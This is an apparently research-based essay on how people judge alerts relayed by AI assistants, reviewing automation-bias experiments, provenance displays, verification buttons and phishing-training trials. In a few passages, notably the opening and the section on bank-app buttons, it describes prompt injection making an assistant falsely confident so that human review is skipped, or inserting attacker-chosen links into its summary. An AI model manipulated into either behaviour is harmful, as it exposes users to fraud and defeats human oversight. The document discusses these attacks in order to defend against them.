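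If people review only the messages an assistant is unsure about, its confidence must be well calibrated, so that statements it rates 90% likely are true nine times in ten. But an attacker can use prompt injection to make the assistant confident about messages it should doubt, and no person would then review them. For requests to move money, it would be safer to send every message to a person, however confident the assistant is.

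### Showing where an alert came from

The designs so far would suit almost any AI adviser. An interface for relayed alerts can also show where an alert came from, and an obvious improvement is to display the original message and its sender beside the assistant's summary.

The interface has to take the sender's name from a source the attacker can't write to. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of provenance. Claimed provenance is a statement in the text about its own origin, such as "This is a message from your bank". Role-based provenance is the text's position in the model's input, such as the place reserved for tool output. Authenticated provenance is an origin that software has established outside the text.

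The paper shows that the text of a message can't prove who sent it if a bank and a thief could both have written it. A model that gives extra weight to messages that look like the bank's will give the same weight to a good forgery. The solution is a tag that only the real sender can produce, because making it requires a secret key. Software checks the tag before the message reaches the model, and a forger without the key has almost no chance of passing.

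Email already has such a system, called DKIM, which lets the sender's domain sign its messages. But a valid signature proves only which domain sent an email. Egelman and colleagues set up DKIM on the server that sent their phishing emails so that email providers would filter out fewer of them. An assistant that showed a green tick beside every signed email could therefore have marked the fakes as genuine. An assistant also needs to compare the verified domain with the bank's real one, which it could take from a list that the user or the email provider maintains.

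The interface can also separate the sender's words from the assistant's. *GenProve* (2026) proposes labelling each sentence of a model's answer as a quotation, a compression of several source sentences or an inference from them. In the bank example, "new sign-in from an unrecognised phone" would be a quotation, and "your account is compromised" would be an inference. The paper's definition of quotation includes close paraphrase, which is too loose for alerts because a close paraphrase that changes "may be" to "is" gives a very different warning. An alert should put only exact words in quotation marks, and ordinary software can confirm that they appear in the email.

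There is little evidence on how well such displays work. *PaperTrail* (2026), which presents a system for tracing claims in research papers, notes that few researchers have studied how experts use provenance cues. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports a trial in which eight people checked a model's answers about documents such as police reports. Without source passages, they often resorted to keyword searches. With passages chosen to account for the answer, they judged the amount of information about right 82% of the time. Long passages were hard to interpret even when every part was necessary, which suggests that an alert should show the one or two sentences behind it rather than a whole thread.

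These eight people gave opinions about usefulness, so the trial doesn't show whether they caught more errors. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues provide better evidence. They found that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, but they studied factual questions, where a source can contradict a wrong answer. A phishing email instead supports the false alert. Showing the email restores clues such as a strange sender address, but it doesn't provide an independent check.

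### A check that the message does not control

Users can check a bank alert independently in the bank's own app or website. An assistant can make this easier by showing a button next to the alert to open the app. The button must take its destination from the phone's installed apps or a saved address, never from the email. If the model can write links into its summary, an attacker can get it to write one labelled "Check your account", so the button also has to be a fixed part of the interface that the model's text can't imitate.

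The same rule applies to phone numbers. The assistant could remove every number and link that came with the alert and show the number the user saved when they opened the account instead. A business could do the same when it receives notice of a change to a supplier's bank details, using the supplier's number from its own records.

No experiment has tested such a button with relayed alerts. The case for it rests on the calculation that a two-minute check is worth making in nearly every doubtful case, and on indirect evidence. People check more when checking takes less effort, and the inspection tasks helped when they involved comparing a link with what the user expected. But the students in the cockpit study ignored gauges that were right in front of them, so displaying the result of the check, such as the last three sign-ins fetched directly from the bank, might help more than a button. The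 bank would then have to give the assistant access to the account, which creates risks if an attacker takes control of the assistant.

### The bank alert, rebuilt

The original alert was "Your bank account is compromised. You must act now." A version that uses the best of these ideas might look like this:

> Possible new sign-in to your bank account
>
> Your bank's verified address sent this at 07:14: "We noticed a sign-in from a new device. If this was you, you can ignore this message."
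>
> This assistant cannot see your account and does not know whether anyone has broken in.
>
> Button: Open your bank's app

The revised alert no longer makes a stronger claim than the email. It gives the user something to compare with their own memory, and the only action it offers is also the best check. If the email had come from an unfamiliar domain, the second line would have given that domain and noted that it doesn't match the bank's. If the email had asked the user to transfer money, the assistant would have shown a full-screen warning and made them open the bank's app before continuing.

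The evidence for these features varies:

| Feature | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Interrupting the user before a dangerous action | Tested on phishing links. It worked best when it compared the destination with what the user expected |
| Reserving interruptions for the most serious alerts | Compared at two hospitals, without checking which alerts were right |
| Admitting what the assistant doesn't know | Tested on medical questions, where accuracy rose |
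| Showing the original words | Tested on factual questions, but not on messages written to deceive |
| Naming a sender that software has verified | Sound in theory, but untested with people reading alerts |
| Separating quoted words from the assistant's own | Proposed only |
| A button that opens the bank's app | Proposed only |

Nobody has tested the whole combination, and the parts may interfere with each other. The words "verified address" could make people trust a message that a thief sent from a hacked account at the bank, just as Li and colleagues' warnings made some participants feel safer. The admission of ignorance might lead some users to dismiss real break-ins. Researchers could measure both effects by adding this version as a fifth group in the experiment described earlier.

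## Do training and accountability help people judge alerts?

The redesigned bank alert would help only people whose assistant shows it, whereas training could still help people who switch assistants. The simplest training is to tell people that the assistant sometimes makes mistakes. But the students with the faulty cockpit aid and the medical students with the faulty drug alerts already knew this, and both groups followed about 65% of the wrong alerts they saw. Researchers in Berlin tested whether people learn more from experiencing a failure than from hearing that one may happen.

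### Learning from a failure

Participants in the Berlin experiments ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft, in which valves occasionally leaked or sensors broke. When an automated aid detected a fault, it raised an alarm, then diagnosed the problem and recommended a repair. Participants could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs of recent readings. Each reading vanished after ten seconds, so the log of clicks shows what people looked at and when.

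*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an early experiment in which some participants received wrong diagnoses during practice, while others were only told that the aid might fail. The first group checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but when the aid raised no alarm, they looked at the readings no more often than the others did. Practice also didn't stop everyone from following wrong diagnoses. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports that between 20% and 75% of participants followed one across several of the Berlin experiments.

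Bahner and colleagues then tested the effect of practicing with missed alarms. They warned 24 engineering students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during practice, and an experimenter made sure they knew about both. In the 100-minute test, the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

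| | Warned only | Warned and experienced misses |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while no alarm sounded | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Practice helped students handle the first miss. Students who had only heard a warning seem to have learned the same lesson from that miss, because they did about as well as the others on the next one. Each group had about ten students, so the exact percentages mean little, but a gap of 80% to 18% is hard to attribute to chance.

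None of these misses made students more careful about the diagnosis. Similarly, a user who finds that their assistant left out a bank notice may check their account more often, yet believe the next alert as readily as before. Bahner and colleagues think people should distrust only the function that failed. That makes sense if the functions fail independently. In an AI assistant, the same language model may both select which emails to mention and write the summary, so a failure at one job may be a reason to doubt the other.

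Reichenbach and colleagues tested whether the benefit of having seen an aid fail wears off. Their 88 engineering students had first passed a test of diagnosing faults by hand. The aid then gave them either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one. Half had also received a wrong diagnosis at the start. The table shows how many students followed the final wrong diagnosis.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
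|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, one earlier failure reduced the share of students who followed the wrong diagnosis from 20% to 5%. But after 20 correct diagnoses, the difference was only one student, so the benefit may have been fading.

The students' clicks suggest a longer effect. Their stated trust recovered from the early failure after about 20 correct diagnoses, but for the whole two hours they kept checking more than students who had seen no failure. They looked at 97% of the relevant readings, compared with the other group's 92%, and took no longer to decide. Someone who gets one bank alert a month would need nearly two years to see 20 correct ones, and a two-hour laboratory study can't show whether the extra checking would last that long.

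Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had looked at all the readings they needed to reject it. Four of the five could not correctly recall what they had seen, and three of those remembered a gas flow as normal when it was far too low. The pilots who remembered signs of an engine fire that had never appeared made a similar mistake. The fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and could not explain why he had followed the aid. A user who has learned to open the bank's app after every alert could also glance at the list of sign-ins without taking it in.

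Still, more checking should usually make people better at telling right diagnoses from wrong ones, since the students had the information to judge each diagnosis themselves. Neither paper reports how often the students rejected correct diagnoses, which would be useful to know.

### Explaining the bias, or telling people to verify

A warning can work better if it also explains how people tend to respond to automation. In the experiment with students who flew alone or in pairs, Skitka compared three versions of the training. All students heard that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right.

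| What the students heard | Wrong directives followed (of 6) |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid's directives | 3.84 (64%) |
| They must check every directive | 3.31 (55%) |
| They must check, and people tend to over-rely on such aids in two specific ways | 2.59 (43%) |

The version that explained omission and commission errors significantly reduced the number of wrong directives students followed, but simply ordering them to check did not. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every directive, which had no effect, perhaps because it appeared whether the directive was right or wrong. As reported earlier, adding a second person didn't help either.

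Even after the best training, students followed 43% of wrong directives within about an hour of learning that people make exactly this mistake.

The results also don't show whether the training improved students' judgement, because Skitka does not report how often each group followed correct directives. Suppose the untrained students followed 94% of them, as in the earlier cockpit experiment. If the trained students did too, the training raised their d′ from about 1.2 to 1.7. But if they followed only 85%, their d′ stayed at about 1.2 and the training only made them more suspicious. The first possibility is more likely in this task, since students could settle any doubt by glancing at the gauges, but this is a guess.

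None of the three versions reduced omission errors. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), the journal version of the study, reports the same split. Training likely fails here because nothing prompts people to remember it when the system misses an event, as a directive would. To catch the event, they have to keep watching the gauges even when nothing seems to be happening. The Berlin students watched more closely after experiencing misses, so experience may reduce omission errors even though explanation doesn't.

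This matters less for a bank account than for a cockpit. So few of the events that raise no alert are break-ins that someone who learned to be always vigilant would usually waste far more time than they saved.

There is less evidence about professionals. Skitka mentions a related NASA simulation in which two-pilot crews also made these errors. No pilots flew alone in that simulation, so it can't show whether having a second pilot prevented some errors.

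### Making people answer for their decisions

In the first cockpit experiment, students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong directives. If that feeling causes errors, making people answer for their decisions should lead to fewer errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) and found that students made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

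Mosier and colleagues had already tried the same approach with professional pilots in a 1998 simulator study. They made some pilots more accountable than others, but this had no significant effect on performance. Airline pilots probably already feel responsible for what happens in their aircraft, so an experimenter's instructions add little. Students who take part for course credit probably have much more room to change.

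Mosier and colleagues found that the pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because pilots who are careful by nature may both feel accountable and check their instruments. If so, making other pilots feel accountable would not help. The researchers also made the comparison after seeing the data.

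Most bank customers are in the pilots' position, because they already stand to lose their own savings. Accountability is more likely to change what employees do with an employer's money, but it won't necessarily improve their judgment. Suppose an employee expects a missed break-in to bring ten times as much blame as it deserves, and a needless call to the bank to bring no extra blame. In the earlier example, the threshold for acting would fall from 4.8% to 0.5%. The employee would react to almost every alert, including planted ones, without getting any better at judging them. An employer could avoid this by also holding employees accountable for acting without checking.

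### Phishing training at work

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. This is the closest thing to mass training in judging suspicious messages, and studies of it have included far more people than studies of any cockpit aid.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues report a randomised trial in which they ran ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. Training reduced the rate at which employees fell for the emails by only 1.7%, according to Witts in *Phishing Training Falls Short*. Ho and colleagues also found no significant relationship between how recently employees had completed their annual security course and whether they fell for an email.

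The trial had so many participants that it would almost certainly have detected a large benefit, but the one it found was small. In the earlier example, a user who follows 60% of wrong alerts loses 228 hours per 100 alerts when attackers plant five of them. If training lowered that 60% by 1.7 percentage points and changed nothing else, it would save the user about six hours. Under the same assumptions about hours lost, the link-inspection tasks saved about 100 hours.

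The poor result is partly due to how few people engaged with the lessons. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that three-quarters of users spent a minute or less on the training page, and a third closed it immediately. A lesson that appears after a click also misses people who didn't click that month, though they may fall for the next email.

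The content of the email affected whether people clicked much more than training did. About 2% of recipients clicked a link to update their Outlook password, but 31% clicked one about a supposed change to the vacation policy.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a much better result. Over 12 months, more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies received simulated phishing emails based on 31 templates. The share that succeeded nearly halved within six months and then levelled off. Employees who failed a test and completed the follow-up training were, on average, 70% less likely to repeat the mistake.

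The training in this study was mandatory, which could explain part of the difference from San Diego, where people could close the page. But the size of the decline also depends on which emails people received. If later emails resembled the password message more than the vacation message, failures would have fallen even if nobody had learned anything. Employees may also have learned to recognise their employer's tests rather than real attacks.

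The 70% figure also needs a comparison group. If every employee had a steady 30% chance of falling for any test email and training did nothing, 70% of those who failed one test would still pass the next. The figure would be impressive only if similar employees who failed and got no training repeated the mistake much more often. The randomised trial in San Diego is better evidence about what ordinary phishing training does, although a stricter programme might do more.

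The content of training may matter as well. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which Jensen, Dinger, Wright and Thatcher gave 355 students and staff at a university different kinds of training, then ten days later sent them a fake email asking for their university password. People given "mindfulness" training, which taught them to pause and think about what a message was asking them to do, fell for the email less often than people given extra training in rules for spotting phishing, or none. Whether the training was text only or used another format made no significant difference.

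Someone who has learned to look for odd sender addresses and clumsy spelling can't apply those rules to an AI assistant's fluent summary that shows neither. But the summary still has to include the attacker's request, such as to call an unfamiliar number, so the habit of questioning requests could carry over to relayed alerts. Nobody seems to have tested whether it does.

Counting only the fake emails that people fall for also can't show whether they judge emails better or are just more suspicious of all of them, since an employee who stopped opening links altogether would get a perfect score.

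### Teaching people how AI fails

A small randomised experiment shows that AI literacy teaching can backfire, although it seems more promising because it explains how language models work and why they make mistakes. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025), Puppart and Aru had high-school students solve maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Some of the students first read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly.

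Students adopted 52% of the wrong suggestions. Reading the text did not significantly reduce this, but it did make them ignore more of the correct suggestions. If they followed wrong advice about as often as before and correct advice less often, they had become worse at telling the two apart. General suspicion would have been a better outcome, because it would have led them to reject some of the wrong suggestions too.

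A short text is a weak form of training, but longer courses have not clearly solved the problem. The physicians in the Pakistan trial had all taken a 20-hour course, and wrong recommendations still made their diagnoses much less accurate. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether they would have done worse without the course.

Puppart and Aru's students also had few ways to check a suggestion except by solving the puzzle themselves. Knowing that a model makes mistakes doesn't help much if a person can't tell which answers are wrong. In the Berlin experiments, people had learned to diagnose faults by hand before they used the aid, which is probably one reason they followed fewer wrong diagnoses in the later study. For a bank alert, the equivalent training would teach people how to find recent sign-ins in the bank's app and what a real break-in looks like there.

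### Coaching people to act on good alerts

Training usually aims to make people more careful, but the officers in the Kenyan randomised trial more often went wrong by ignoring good advice. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, had already worked with OpenAI to try to address this. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians saw warnings from AI Consult and others did not.

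At Penda, colleagues who knew the tool well coached other clinicians, and managers tracked how often each clinician left a red alert unresolved at the end of a visit and gave them feedback. At first, clinicians who could see the alerts left red alerts unresolved in about 35% to 40% of visits, no better than clinicians for whom the tool ran in the background without showing alerts. After the coaching, the rate fell to about 20% for clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% for those who couldn't.

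Patient care seems to have improved too. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who saw the tool's advice. But every clinician with the tool received the coaching, so the study can't separate the effect of coaching from the effects of growing familiarity with the tool or improvements to the software. OpenAI supplied the model and helped run the study, so it had an interest in a good result.

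The measure Penda used for feedback also rewards agreement with the tool. A clinician could turn a red alert green by treating the patient better, by changing only the record, or by following bad advice. Such coaching makes clinicians readier to act on alerts, but it doesn't necessarily make them better at telling good alerts from bad ones.

Getting clinicians to follow more red alerts was probably still the right aim. Nearly all of the advice in these alerts was sound in the later randomised trial, so clinicians who follow more of it will usually do better. The same coaching would be a mistake where most alerts are false and checking is easy, or where attackers can plant alerts. For example, if an employer praises staff for clearing every urgent item in an inbox summary, an attacker who plants one is more likely to succeed.

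Managers could instead reward checking, for example by crediting Penda's clinicians for rejecting a red alert with a good reason, or office workers for confirming a change of bank details with the supplier. To learn whether either group was improving, managers would need someone to independently review a sample of the alerts, as the physicians did in Kenya. Such a review takes much more work than counting unresolved alerts.

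### How long training lasts and what it carries over to

Researchers measured most of these effects over short periods or while the training was still under way. The Berlin students worked for a couple of hours, and the mindfulness experiment measured its effect after ten days. The year-long phishing study found a lasting decline, but the test emails continued throughout, and Penda's managers were still giving feedback when the number of ignored alerts fell. These results can't show how people would behave a year after the training stopped.

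It is harder to make training carry over from one kind of error to another. Even within one session with one aid, practice with missed alarms did not help people reject wrong diagnoses, so a programme for AI assistants would need to include both kinds of error, as well as planted alerts. Someone who has seen an assistant mistake a new phone for a thief's may learn to ask whether they have bought a phone lately, which won't protect them from a message about a "frozen" account. A single habit, such as always opening the bank's own app, could cover all these cases, provided people pay attention to what the app shows.

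An assistant could provide the practice by occasionally sending a false alert and revealing that it was false as soon as the user responded. Each drill would add a false alarm, so a smaller share of alerts would be true. If a user gets 12 bank alerts a year and two are true, four drills would reduce that share from 17% to 12.5%. The user might also dismiss a real alert as a drill. The assistant could add practice alerts that describe a simulated break-in and score the user on whether they checked, which would at least avoid teaching them that doing nothing is always safest.
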